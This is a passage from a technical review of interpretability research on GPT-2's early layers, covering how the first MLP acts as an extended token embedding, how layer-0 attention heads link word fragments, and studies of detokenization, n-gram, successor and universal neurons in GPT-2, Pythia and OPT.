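Wang and colleagues did a version of this calculation for three heads in layers 9 and 10 that copy the correct name to the output. They took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP, applied a head's matrix, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. Over 1,000 samples, it was among them more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. Two other heads push the model away from the name they attend to. With the sign reversed, the name was in the top five 98% of the time for these heads, compared with 12% for an average head.

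However, the residual stream after MLP0 also contains the raw embedding, the position embedding and the output of layer-0 attention. The high scores show that the name is available after layer 0 in a form these heads can copy, but not how much MLP0 contributes to this.

McDougall and colleagues isolated MLP0's contribution for one of those two suppressing heads, head 10.7. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the formula put the token itself among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowers most. By chance, this would happen for about 0.02% of tokens. In real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time. The weights therefore predict the head's behavior in real text quite well, at least in this respect. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the".

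They did a similar calculation for where the head attends. The head should attend to earlier copies of whatever token the model is about to predict, so they used output vectors as queries and MLP0's outputs as keys. For 95.72% of tokens, the best-matching key was the token's own. The match was much worse when they used MLP0's outputs as both queries and keys.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce its output, so a token's output vector is also its raw embedding, apart from some rescaling by the TransformerLens library. The comparison is therefore the closest thing to a test of raw against effective embeddings, although it varies only the query. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, gave the opposite result, with MLP0's outputs working much better as queries than the output vectors did. This fits the claim well, because head 3.0 has to recognise the token at its own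 position, which at layer 3 should be in the form that MLP0 gives it. By layer 10 the model has formed a prediction, and head 10.7 looks for that prediction in the form used at the output.

In another calculation, McDougall and colleagues used the vectors from actual name-completion prompts to split head 10.7's preference for one name over the other into contributions from the model's components. MLP0 contributed most on the side of the names the head attends to. But the single-token vector can match well in such rankings without capturing everything. When the same team substituted it for the head's real input, the head lost a large part of its attention to the important tokens.

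### Successor heads and other models

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) applied the same formula to several families of models. A successor head turns an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, so attending to "Monday" raises the score of "Tuesday". The researchers tested eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. For each token, they checked whether a head raised the score of its successor more than that of any other token of the same kind. They counted it as a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but none in GPT-2 Large.

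Pythia has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so its result adds to the evidence that tying the two isn't the only reason models re-encode their tokens. Pythia also runs attention and MLP in parallel, as GPT-J does, so the formula's assumption about context is true by design in Pythia but only approximate in GPT-2.

Gould and colleagues also tested whether the first MLP's output identifies the token. They trained a linear map to convert this output into the form that the output matrix takes as input, and recovered the right token for 97.4% of 1,000 tokens not used in training. An embedding must identify its token, but this is not a very demanding test, because the layer's input already identifies the token and many ways of transforming that input would keep tokens distinguishable. The result shows that later layers could use the output as an embedding, but it doesn't show that they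 do.

The first MLP's output also seems to organise tokens by meaning. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the last digit of a numeral from this output. It was then correct on 94 of 102 number words, months, days and Roman numerals, none of which it had seen in training. Some neurons in the layer also respond to every tenth number. A shared code for "2", "second" and "February" would let one attention head use the same weights to find the successor of each. The raw embeddings might already have some of this structure, and it's hard to say how much the MLP adds without training the same classifier on them.

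A further test rules out that MLP0 computes the successor itself and the later head only copies it. Gould and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the best prediction available just after MLP0, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B. This prediction was the successor less than 1% of the time. Typical predictions were "_time" after "_first" and "_morning" after "_Sunday". These are common word pairs, as one would expect if the first layer helps the model learn bigram statistics.

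None of these three studies of attention heads seems to report its main scores with raw embeddings in place of MLP0's output. This is strange, since the calculation is easy. The scores show that the effective embedding works well for certain heads, but they give little indication of how much better it works than the raw one. A related method mentioned earlier did better without the first MLP on Llama-3.1 70B, so the difference may well vary between models.

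The tests cover the different models unevenly:

| Test | GPT-2 small | Other GPT-2 sizes | Other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating all or part of the first MLP | Names, sequences, singular and plural | Singular and plural in GPT-2 medium | Small text-to-SQL models |
| Deleting the raw embedding after layer 0 | Ordinary text | None found | None found |
| Reading heads through the first MLP | Copying, suppressing and successor heads | Successor heads | Successor heads in Pythia and Llama-2 |
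| Recovering the token from the first MLP's output | None found | None found | Pythia-1.4B |

The work from 2025 and 2026 informs the choice of ablation method and adds the figure for MLP11, but it doesn't repeat the main tests of MLP0. Deleting the raw embedding is probably the best test to replicate. It needs no special prompts, and in a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices it would show whether later layers still don't use the raw embedding.

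A more decisive experiment would replace MLP0's output at every position with its output for the current token alone, then measure the loss on ordinary text. Call this loss $L_{\text{table}}$, the normal loss $L$, and the loss with the best constant output $L_{\text{const}}$. The share of MLP0's usefulness that the current token accounts for is then

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{const}} - L_{\text{table}}}{L_{\text{const}} - L}$$

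If $R$ were close to 1, MLP0 would be an embedding for most practical purposes. A much lower value would mean that the model relies on the part of MLP0's output that depends on position and context, no matter how much damage removing the whole layer does. None of the studies above reports $R$.

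## How the first attention layer links neighbouring tokens

An MLP works on one position at a time, so MLP0 can respond to "sapiens" as a word only if attention in layer 0 has already moved information from "_sap" to the position of "iens". The heads can move only fairly simple information. They read the raw starting vectors, so each head's output is a weighted average of fixed linear functions of the tokens it attends to and their positions. A head can add the information that "_sap" came just before, but most of the combining of the two tokens happens in the neurons.

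Attention patterns are easier to study in the first layer than in later layers because the input to the first layer's heads contains only tokens and positions. Researchers can therefore work out most of where these heads attend from the weights, without running the model on text.

### Six parts of an attention score

Kamoda and colleagues split each head's attention score into six terms. They first merged every step of LayerNorm except the division into the head's own weights, which doesn't change what the head does. The score for attending from position $i$ back to position $j$ is then

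$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top W e_j + p_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W e_j + e_i^\top W p_j}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top e_j + b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$, $p_i$ is the position vector, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides their sum. $W$ combines the head's query and key weights, and $b$ comes from the constant in the head's query. The constant in the key has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every position's score and only differences between scores affect the attention weights.

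To see how much each term matters, they removed one at a time and measured how far the attention weights moved.

| Term | Depends on | Behaviour in layer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $e_i^\top W e_j$ | Both tokens | Large effect; matches particular pairs of tokens |
| $p_i^\top W p_j$ | Both positions | Large effect; wavy, but higher for nearby positions |
| $p_i^\top W e_j$ | Current position, attended token | Small effect |
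| $e_i^\top W p_j$ | Current token, attended position | Small effect |
| $b^\top e_j$ | Attended token only | Large effect; follows token frequency in several heads |
| $b^\top p_j$ | Attended position only | Large effect; rises almost linearly with position |

The split is exact, but the terms aren't completely independent, because each $\sigma$ depends on both the token and the position. This matters most at the start of a text, where the first position vector's unusually large variance makes $\sigma$ large. Dividing a negative score by a large $\sigma$ brings it closer to zero, and so makes it higher than the more negative scores elsewhere. A head can therefore put a lot of attention on the first token in a short text, but in a longer one nearby tokens score higher.

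### From "iens" back to "_sap"

The token–token term is the one that could link the pieces of a word. Kamoda and colleagues fixed "iens" as the current token and calculated this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, "_sap" ranked first, "Al" second and "_al" fifth, which form "sapiens", "Aliens" and "aliens" when joined to "iens". Head 4 also ranked "_sap" first.

Other words and names gave similar results. For "yo", heads 3 and 7 both ranked "Tok" first. For "_Korea", head 7 ranked "_North" first and "_South" third, and for "_chloride" its top eight included aluminum, copper, vinyl, sodium and platinum. (For "_Jackson", the main text of the paper has "_Peter" in first place and the appendix has "_Michael", without an explanation.)

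These are chosen examples, so the researchers also tested the whole vocabulary. For each current token, they checked how well a head's ranking picked out the tokens that often come directly before it in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The score, AUROC, is 1 if the frequent predecessors are all at the top of the ranking and about 0.5 if the ranking is random. Head 7 had the highest average, at 0.88, followed by head 11 at 0.81. Head 1 averaged 0.40, so it ranked frequent predecessors lower than chance.

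Not every frequent pair is a split word, though. "_of" and "_the" often occur together, but they don't form a word for the model to rebuild. Part of head 7's score may also come from a general preference for common words rather than from matching particular pairs. One researcher, who worked through the attention weights of layer 0 by hand, found that the token–token score for "_in" in head 7 was high for every current token, averaging 15.2. Common words such as "_in" come before many tokens, so a general preference for them would raise the AUROC.

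In the complete score, the term that depends only on the attended token works against this preference. In head 7, its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68, so it lowers the scores of common words. The by-hand study likewise found that the constants in this head more than cancel its average preference for particular tokens. Subtracting each token's average score before ranking could correct the test, but Kamoda and colleagues don't report doing this. The examples of "_sap" and "Tok" are hard to explain by frequency, so head 7 clearly does some matching, but it's less clear how much of the gap between 0.5 and 0.88 comes from that matching.

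### Why nearby tokens get more attention

A match is only useful if the two tokens are close together. An "Al" three paragraphs back is not part of the same word as the current "iens". The two position terms provide most of the preference for nearby tokens.

The term that depends only on the attended position rises almost steadily through the text. Because GPT-2 can't attend to later positions, the highest available scores are always near the current token. The position–position term adds a wave that also peaks near the current token. Once the model converts the scores into attention weights, the wave almost disappears, leaving a strong preference for the last few tokens.

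Suppose that a head's score falls by $m$ for each step back. A matching token $d$ positions back then gets more attention than the current token only if

$$(\text{token score of the match}) - (\text{token score of the current token}) > m\,d$$

A head with a large $m$ attends only to matches within a few positions. The by-hand study found that heads 3, 4 and 7 have the steepest slopes in the layer, and these heads also link the pieces of words most clearly. The linked tokens don't have to be adjacent. Heads 3 and 7 link "_century" to numbers such as "_19" and "_21", and in "19th century" the number is two positions back because "th" is a separate token.

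Kamoda and colleagues compared their predictions with average attention weights on OpenWebText at position 500. For head 7, the position terms alone predicted the pattern well, with most attention on the nearest tokens. The position terms failed to predict the pattern for head 1, which mostly attends to the current token. Its token–token scores range from about −50 to well over 100 and are highest for identical tokens, so position has little influence on where it attends.

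The model keeps token and position information mostly separate, which helps. According to the by-hand study, about 60 of the 768 dimensions hold nearly all the position information, and setting the position vectors to zero in the other dimensions hardly changed the loss. Removing token information from the 30 or so most positional dimensions at the input, while leaving the output matrix alone, even lowered the loss slightly. GPT-2 could not have learned to do this because its input embedding and output matrix share weights, so this looks like another small drawback of the tied embedding.

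### Twelve heads with different jobs

The by-hand study sorted all 12 heads by the token pairs with the highest scores. It's one person's reading of the weights, but it agrees fairly well with the bigram test:

| Heads | Main targets | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | The start of the current word or name | 0.63, 0.69, 0.88 |
| 6 | The same, mainly in foreign names and code, over longer distances | 0.79 |
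| 1, 5, 10 | Copies of the current token | 0.40, 0.29, 0.62 |
| 0, 2, 8 | Words that indicate the topic | 0.73, 0.55, 0.44 |
| 9 | Words of moderately similar meaning, such as other places | 0.40 |
| 11 | Unclear; perhaps topic words in games and fiction | 0.81 |

Head 11 is the main exception. It has the second-highest AUROC, but the by-hand study found less structure in it than in any other head, and a separate analysis of the weights found that it spreads its attention almost evenly over the whole text. Such a head can't do much to join "_sap" to "iens", whatever its token–token scores are. So the AUROC isn't enough to identify the heads that rebuild words, because it leaves out position.

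A common way to find previous-token heads could miss heads that attend to the previous token mainly when the two tokens belong together. Wang and colleagues scored heads on sequences of random tokens, which contain few real words, so such heads would get a low score. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) follows this approach and lists ten previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, none of them in layer 0.

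*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) breaks the combined output of each attention layer into learned features. In layer 0, these include features for single tokens such as "of", for topics such as cars and solar power, and for bigrams, such as any token that follows an "S". The bigram features are evidence that layer 0 attention brings information about the preceding token to the current position, at least for some pairs.

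The same paper estimates that over 90% of GPT-2 small's heads do at least two different things, so the labels in the table are probably oversimplified. For example, the six features most closely tied to head 0.1 are all variants of "of", even though the head is known for attending to copies.

### Heads that attend to copies

Three layer-0 heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. Head 0.1 attends to nearby copies, and its attention falls off exponentially with distance. Head 0.5 spreads its attention over copies anywhere in the text, although it treats a few very common tokens such as "." and "_and" as a group. Head 0.10 puts only about a quarter of its attention on copies.

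Wang and colleagues found that head 0.1 was among the three strongest duplicate-token heads in the model on repeated random sequences. Head 0.10 did not stand out on that test, but they noticed that in ordinary text it attends from a repeated name to an earlier copy.

These heads move information between positions, but most of it is information the current position already has. If a head attends only to copies of token $t$, at positions $i_1, \dots, i_n$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, its output is roughly

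$$\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\,W_{OV}\Big(e_t + \sum_k w_k\, p_{i_k}\Big)$$

leaving out constants and treating $\sigma$ as fixed for the token. The current position counts as one of the copies. The part with $e_t$ is the same wherever $t$ occurs, so it works like a second token embedding. Only the part with the positions depends on the context.

Some MLP0 neurons respond to that positional part. An analysis of neuron 1168 found that head 0.5's contribution to its input falls almost linearly as the attended position gets later. Other parts of the input largely cancel this slope when the current token has no earlier copy. When there are earlier copies, the head averages over their positions, and because these are earlier, the neuron's input rises. Copies an average of 100 tokens back raise it by about 1.0.

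The neuron therefore responds more strongly to a word when its previous occurrences are further away. It tends to activate on key terms that come up perhaps once a paragraph, while very common words repeat too soon to activate it strongly. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* describes a toy version of a related mechanism that GPT-2 seems to use to measure the distance between copies of a token. The analysis of neuron 1168 did not cover how the current token's own embedding affects the neuron, or whether later layers use its output. Still, the neuron's response to a token depends on the tokens before it, which a table with one entry per token could not reproduce.

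### Neurons that respond to the surrounding text

Stronger evidence of context in MLP0 comes from heads with a wider range. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10. Their attention decays slowly with distance and depends only weakly on which tokens are there, so together they compute something close to a weighted average of the recent text. For neuron $k$, their combined contribution to its input is roughly

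$$\sum_i \pi_i\, c_k(x_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is a weight that depends on how far back position $i$ is, and $c_k(x_i)$ is a fixed number for the token $x_i$ at that position. One ordinary text is enough to estimate how the heads normalise their attention. The rest comes from the weights.

This formula shows which words raise or lower a neuron's activation when they appear anywhere nearby. For neuron 704, "UK", "centre", "favour" and "NHS" raise it, while "color", "mom", "Texas" and "gotten" lower it. The neuron distinguishes British and Commonwealth English from American English. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious texts or code.

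Gibson compared the formula with the heads' actual contributions on 1,000 texts. The median correlation across the selected neurons was 0.95, and the formula left about 14% of the variance unexplained. It was less accurate on texts, such as the Bible, that have an unusual share of very common words.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that MLP0 receives little information except the current token. But the number of such neurons doesn't measure how common they are, because Gibson set the selection threshold so that at least 100 of the 3,072 would pass. The tests also always put the word "the" at the current position, and a token with more content of its own might dominate the same neurons. Information that a text is British doesn't explain how "_sap" and "iens" combine, so this is evidence against a pure single-token table but not for detokenization.

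### What the scores leave out

Kamoda and colleagues explain where the layer-0 heads attend, but they don't analyse what the heads write after attending to "_sap", or what MLP0 does with it. A head could attend to the right token and still pass on nothing that helps identify the word. The by-hand study also covers only the attention scores, not the MLP. Extending it to the MLP is harder partly because its approximation of LayerNorm made the scores in one example too low by 0.5 to 1. An error that is nearly the same at every position hardly changes the attention weights, but a neuron's response depends on the absolute size of its input.

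Both analyses also depend on features of GPT-2 that many newer models lack. Models with rotary position encoding have no separate position vectors to split off, and Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no constants in their queries, so some of the six terms don't exist in these models.

Kamoda and colleagues also note that a word that is a single token doesn't need joining to its neighbour, so something has to switch the mechanism off. They leave explaining how and where this happens in the weights to future work. The by-hand study suggests a partial explanation. The scores of heads 3, 4 and 7 vary most when the current token is a fragment of a word or name. For other tokens, no earlier token gets a large enough bonus to overcome the position slope, so much of the attention should stay on the current token.

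This would only weaken the mechanism, though, because the attention weights must sum to 1 and the nearest neighbours would still get some of the attention. The heads might write very little when they attend to a token that doesn't begin a word, or the neurons in MLP0 might not respond to what the heads write. Nobody seems to have checked which of these happens.

### Whether layer-0 attention does little

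The attention heads in layer 0 link the pieces of words, find repeated tokens and summarise the topic, and removing a single head can seriously damage the model's performance. Nanda commented on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* that attention in layer 0 "isn't used for much", which looks wrong as a claim about these heads.

Layer-0 attention may still bring little *context* into MLP0 at a typical position. Heads 0.1 and 0.5 mostly re-encode the current token, and other heads partly do so when they find no match. This re-encoding belongs to the single-token table, even though attention computes it. It might also explain why removing head 0.1 did so much damage to number words in the experiments by Lan and colleagues, although it wouldn't explain why numerals were almost unaffected.

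This also affects how to calculate an effective embedding. For heads 0.1 and 0.5, making each token attend only to itself gives nearly the same output as in real text, so leaving these heads out of the calculation discards information that is always there. Self-attention alone works badly for head 0.7 at "iens", where the head should normally attend to "_sap". It would make more sense to include some heads and leave out others than to treat all 12 alike.

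To see how MLP0 can be both a table and a first step in rebuilding words, write its input (before LayerNorm) as

$$x_{\text{mid}} = y_t + p_i + c$$

where $y_t$ is the current token's embedding plus whatever attention always adds for that token, and $c$ is what the heads bring from the context. If $c$ is small, or lies in directions to which few neurons respond, the output is close to a fixed row for $t$. If $c$ contains a strong signal from "_sap", certain neurons can respond to the combination.

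A hypothetical neuron might receive 3 from "iens", 3 from a nearby "_sap" and a constant −4. With both tokens present, its input is 2 and its output after GELU is about 1.95. With only one of them, the input is −1 and the output is about −0.16. With neither, the output is practically zero. A few neurons like this would change MLP0's output for "sapiens" and "aliens" while leaving its output for "_table" almost unchanged. Causal experiments on twelve models in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) support the view that attention supplies a weak signal, which an early MLP combines with the current token.

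If this is right, replacing MLP0's output with the single-token table's row for the current token should increase the loss only a little on whole words, but much more at the last token of a split word or a familiar name. The replacement's effect on the neurons that respond to British spelling should instead be a small increase at nearly every position. Measuring the increase separately for whole words and for the ends of split words would show which kind of context MLP0 depends on more.

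## Early neurons that respond to words and n-grams

Once attention has moved information about "_sap" to the position of "iens", MLP neurons can respond to the combination of the two tokens.

### How one neuron detects a pair

A neuron like the hypothetical one for "sapiens" could respond to the two-token phrase "social security". Let $a$ be 1 if an attention head finds "_social" just before the current position, and let $b$ be 1 if the current token is "_security". Each is 0 otherwise. Suppose the neuron's input, before GELU, is $2a + 2b - 3$.

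| "_social" before? | "_security" now? | Input | Output after GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.84 |
| Yes | No | −1 | −0.16 |
| No | Yes | −1 | −0.16 |
| No | No | −3 | 0.00 |

"_social" raises the output by 1.00 if the current token is "_security" and lowers it by 0.16 if not. In a linear function, it would change the output by the same amount in both cases.

The −0.16 is a small error that also occurs on "social media" and "national security". Multiplying the weights and the constant by five almost removes it, because the output becomes 5 for the full phrase and nearly 0 for anything else. A clean detector therefore tends to have large input weights and a large negative constant.

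In a real model $a$ is rarely exactly 0 or 1, because a head divides its attention among several tokens. If the head gives "_social" only 60% of its attention, $a$ is about 0.6 and the output falls from 0.84 to 0.12. So this neuron depends on a head that attends sharply to the right token.

### Sharing a few neurons among many pairs

GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer, far too few to give each common phrase its own neuron, but phrases can share neurons. Suppose there are ten neurons like the one above and each phrase uses three of them. There are 120 ways to choose three out of ten, so the ten neurons can represent 120 two-word phrases. Each word adds 2 to the input of each of its phrase's three neurons.

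To check for "social security", a later layer adds up the outputs of that phrase's three neurons:

| Phrase in the text | Number of phrases | Sum for "social security" |
|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1 | 2.52 |
| Shares two neurons with it | 21 | 1.68 |
| Shares one neuron with it | 63 | 0.83 |
| Shares no neurons with it | 35 | −0.01 |

If each word belongs to only one phrase, mixing words from two phrases never gives more than 1.68 either. A threshold of about 2.1 would therefore identify "social security" without mistakes, but applying it requires another nonlinear step. A component that only adds the three outputs would get two-thirds of the full signal from each of 21 wrong phrases.

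Words that belong to several phrases cause a worse error. Suppose "social security" uses neurons 1, 2 and 3, "social media" uses 4, 5 and 6, and "prime factors" uses 2, 4 and 5. Then "_social" adds to the input of all six neurons, and "_factors" adds to 2, 4 and 5. "Social factors" therefore produces the full signal for "prime factors", and no threshold can remove it. More neurons would make such errors rarer, but a word like "_of", which is part of thousands of phrases, would still be difficult to handle.

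Sharing neurons works unusually well for n-grams because only one sequence of a given length can end at a given position. "Social security" and "prime factors" never end at the same token, so their signals never add up. Features such as "this text is in French" and "this text is about law" often occur together, so their signals can add up.

In this example each neuron fires on 36 phrases. It would be accurate to report that one of them fires on "social security", but identifying the phrase takes all three neurons together. Whether later layers use the three together is a separate question. Studies of early neurons often don't distinguish between these three findings, although the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

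### The first "de-tokenization" neurons

The term comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, who used it for neurons in the early layers of their own models. These models had 16 to 64 layers and an unusual activation function, SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a softmax over the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Large inputs suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature spread over many neurons is weakened, while a feature with its own neuron keeps its full strength. This was meant to push the model towards one feature per neuron.

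One early neuron in these models fired on "ing" when it completed "Trending", which the tokenizer splits into "Trend" and "ing". Three others fired on "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans, but not on the English word. Separate neurons responded to the character "<" in Python, in chat logs and in XML or HTML. According to Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, other neurons responded to named entities and LaTeX expressions.

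De-tokenization therefore originally meant slightly more than rebuilding split words. A neuron for the German "die" uses the surrounding text to distinguish two words that share a token, without joining any tokens together.

None of this is direct evidence about GPT-2. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress with early neurons in normal models, and their examples mostly come from models built to make neurons easier to understand.

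A blind test compared neurons in normal models and SoLU models. An evaluator looked at about 20 texts on which a neuron fired strongly and had one or two minutes to find a rule that covered at least 80% of the strongest activations. The evaluator found such a rule for about 35% of neurons in normal models and 60% in SoLU models, though the gain was much smaller in the largest model.

They later warned that they had become more pessimistic about this measure because it covers only strong activations. Their models also had an extra LayerNorm after SoLU, which can scale weak signals back up. For one neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", they sorted about a thousand examples by hand. After the LayerNorm, far more of the weak activations had nothing to do with either word. The study shows that early neurons can respond strongly to particular words and phrases, but it gives little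 evidence about what else activates them.

### Compound words in Pythia

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They took the thousand most common two-word sequences in their data, removed those in which one word made the other too predictable, and chose 21 whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security", "prime factors", "living room" and "blood pressure".

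The dataset for each phrase consisted of short texts of 24 tokens. For "social security", the design called for:

- 2,000 texts ending in "social security"
- 4,000 ending in "social" and some other word
- 4,000 ending in some other word and "security"

They then trained a sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use at most $k$ neurons, on the neurons at the last token. Setting $k = 1$ tests whether a single neuron is enough. A neuron that responds only to "security" would do badly because two-thirds of the texts ending in that word are negative examples.

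The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the probe detects):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the compound words, they found many single neurons that separated the positive and negative texts almost perfectly. The study also covered more than 80 other features, such as parts of speech and programming languages. Averaged over all features and models, at the best layer for each, one well-chosen neuron reached an F1 of about 0.83 and eight reached about 0.90. Randomly chosen neurons reached 0.57 and 0.76. (The random scores are fairly high, so even arbitrary neurons contain some information about most features.)

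The nearly perfect neurons looked much less specific in ordinary text. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model fired on "prime factors", but also on "International Coven" and many other unrelated sequences. All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, as one would expect if each responds to many phrases.

A few such neurons together identified a phrase much better than one alone. For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each fired on the phrase and on various other sequences. Those other sequences were mostly different for each neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other sequence they observed. They gave similar examples for all 21 phrases from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia-1B. This is the best evidence in these studies that a small set of early neurons can identify a phrase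 that no single neuron identifies.

The full number is probably higher than three. Typically one to five neurons scored clearly higher than the rest, but the fiftieth-best still scored well. In Pythia-1B, the researchers also replaced the neurons with random combinations of neurons. The best single neurons scored higher than the best random combinations, so the result depends on using actual neurons rather than arbitrary directions in the layer's activity.

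The weights provide some indirect support. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's input constant by the length of its input weight vector. In every model, the early layers stood out for their strongly negative products. This is consistent with clean detectors, which have large weights and a large negative constant.

They motivate this with an idealised case in which $n$ features, only one present at a time, sit at equal distances on a circle of radius $\alpha$ in two dimensions. One ReLU unit per feature (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero) can recover them exactly if

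$$\alpha^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad b = -\alpha^2 \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

where $b$ is the constant. With 5 features, $\alpha$ is about 1.2 and $b$ about −0.45. With 100 features, they are about 22.5 and −506. The more crowded the features are, the larger the weights and constants have to be. But this construction has as many units as features, so it describes crowding in the residual stream and not the sharing of neurons. Something else could also explain the weights.

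These results don't involve layer 0, because the first MLP in Pythia can't depend on neighbouring tokens. The same kind of neuron could appear one layer earlier in GPT-2.

### Token and trigram detectors in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active. This allowed a stricter definition than the one behind the SoLU examples. A neuron counts as a token detector if it meets two conditions for a group of one to five tokens:

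- It is active at least 95% of the time when one of these tokens is present.
- These tokens account for at least 95% of all its activations.

In the lower half of the largest model, 5,351 of the roughly 1.2 million neurons are of this kind. Most of them respond to several forms of one word, so they identify the word quite well but don't distinguish its forms. One in layer 5 detects "weather" with or without a capital letter and a preceding space, and another in layer 10 detects forms of "school".

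The researchers found trigram detectors with the same 95% rules, but allowed up to 50 trigrams per neuron. Larger models had more of these detectors, and the number of trigrams they covered jumped at 30 billion parameters, so it is risky to assume that GPT-2 small has many. Small models may have to rely more on shared neurons because they have fewer neurons to dedicate to specific trigrams.

The token detectors are also spread over many layers. In the 66-billion-parameter model, no layer had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together covered over 10,000, and each layer's tokens were mostly different from those of earlier layers. So at least in large OPT models, later layers continue to add information about single tokens, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the first MLP re-encodes every token for the rest of the network.

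Voita and colleagues then multiplied each detector's output direction by the output matrix to see which tokens it makes more or less likely. The weather detector raises "patterns" and "conditions", which often come after "weather", and lowers "weather" itself. Over 80% of token detectors in the study make the tokens that activate them less likely. Neurons like these could help correct GPT-2's tendency to predict the current token again, which comes from its tied embedding.

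However, this calculation skips all the later layers, as the logit lens does. Those layers may use the same output for something else, and the researchers didn't remove the detectors to find out.

Unlike the others in the family, the 350-million-parameter model has no permanently inactive neurons, and its neurons are much less selective. It applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP block instead of before, which probably explains the difference. If such a small design change can remove the pattern, results from OPT and Pythia may not carry over to GPT-2, which differs from both in several ways.

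### Neurons that recur in retrained copies of GPT-2

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant study for GPT-2. It used five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. Copies of the same size had the same design and training data but started from different random weights. A neuron that appears with the same behaviour in all five copies is less likely to be an accident of training.

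The researchers recorded the activity of every neuron on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron $i$ in the first copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They then subtracted the best correlation available after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer, and averaged over the four other copies:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\right)$$

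Here $\rho$ is the correlation with an actual neuron in copy $m$, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a random mixture. They called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

In GPT-2 small, about 1,530 of 36,864 neurons (4.16%) passed, and in GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 did (about 1.3%). So even among copies trained the same way, the great majority of neurons have no close counterpart.

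To find out what the universal neurons respond to, the researchers ran several hundred automatic tests, mostly on GPT-2 medium. Each test used a yes-or-no label, such as "this token contains a digit", and measured how much of the neuron's variance the label explains:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid \text{no}) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid \text{yes})}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

where $v$ is the neuron's activation and $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the label. A score of 1 means that the label completely determines the activation.

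| Type of neuron | What it responds to | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or word piece | First two layers |
| Alphabet | A single letter, and more weakly tokens that begin with it | A kind of unigram neuron |
| Position | The token's place in the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
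| Syntax | Plurals, negation, verb forms | No particular layers |

Unigram neurons were the most common type. Many had near duplicates that responded to the same word but treated its forms differently. For example, some distinguished between "an" as a separate word, at the start of a longer word and in the middle of one, as in "Gigantism". There were alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 letters.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the token embedding doesn't hold all the useful information about a token and that these neurons give the model an "extended" embedding with more capacity. Their evidence, which comes from the activity of single neurons and not from ablation, independently supports the extended-embedding claim. It also suggests that the extension covers at least the first two MLP layers of GPT-2 medium.

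The responses of some of these neurons may depend on context. A neuron's response at "_an" can depend on earlier tokens, but not on whether the rest of a longer word follows. The tests don't distinguish a response that depends on earlier tokens from a response to the token alone.

The table contains no neurons for phrases or split words, but GPT-2 may still have some. The tests for particular tokens covered the current token or the previous one, but not pairs, so they would probably have missed a neuron for "social security".

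The search also favours neurons that respond to one thing. Suppose every copy of GPT-2 detects "social security" with three neurons that also respond to other phrases, and those other phrases differ between copies. Then no single neuron would have a close match in another copy, even though all five copies detect the phrase. The low share of universal neurons is therefore compatible with a lot of detokenization, though it doesn't show that any takes place.

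### How the strongest examples mislead

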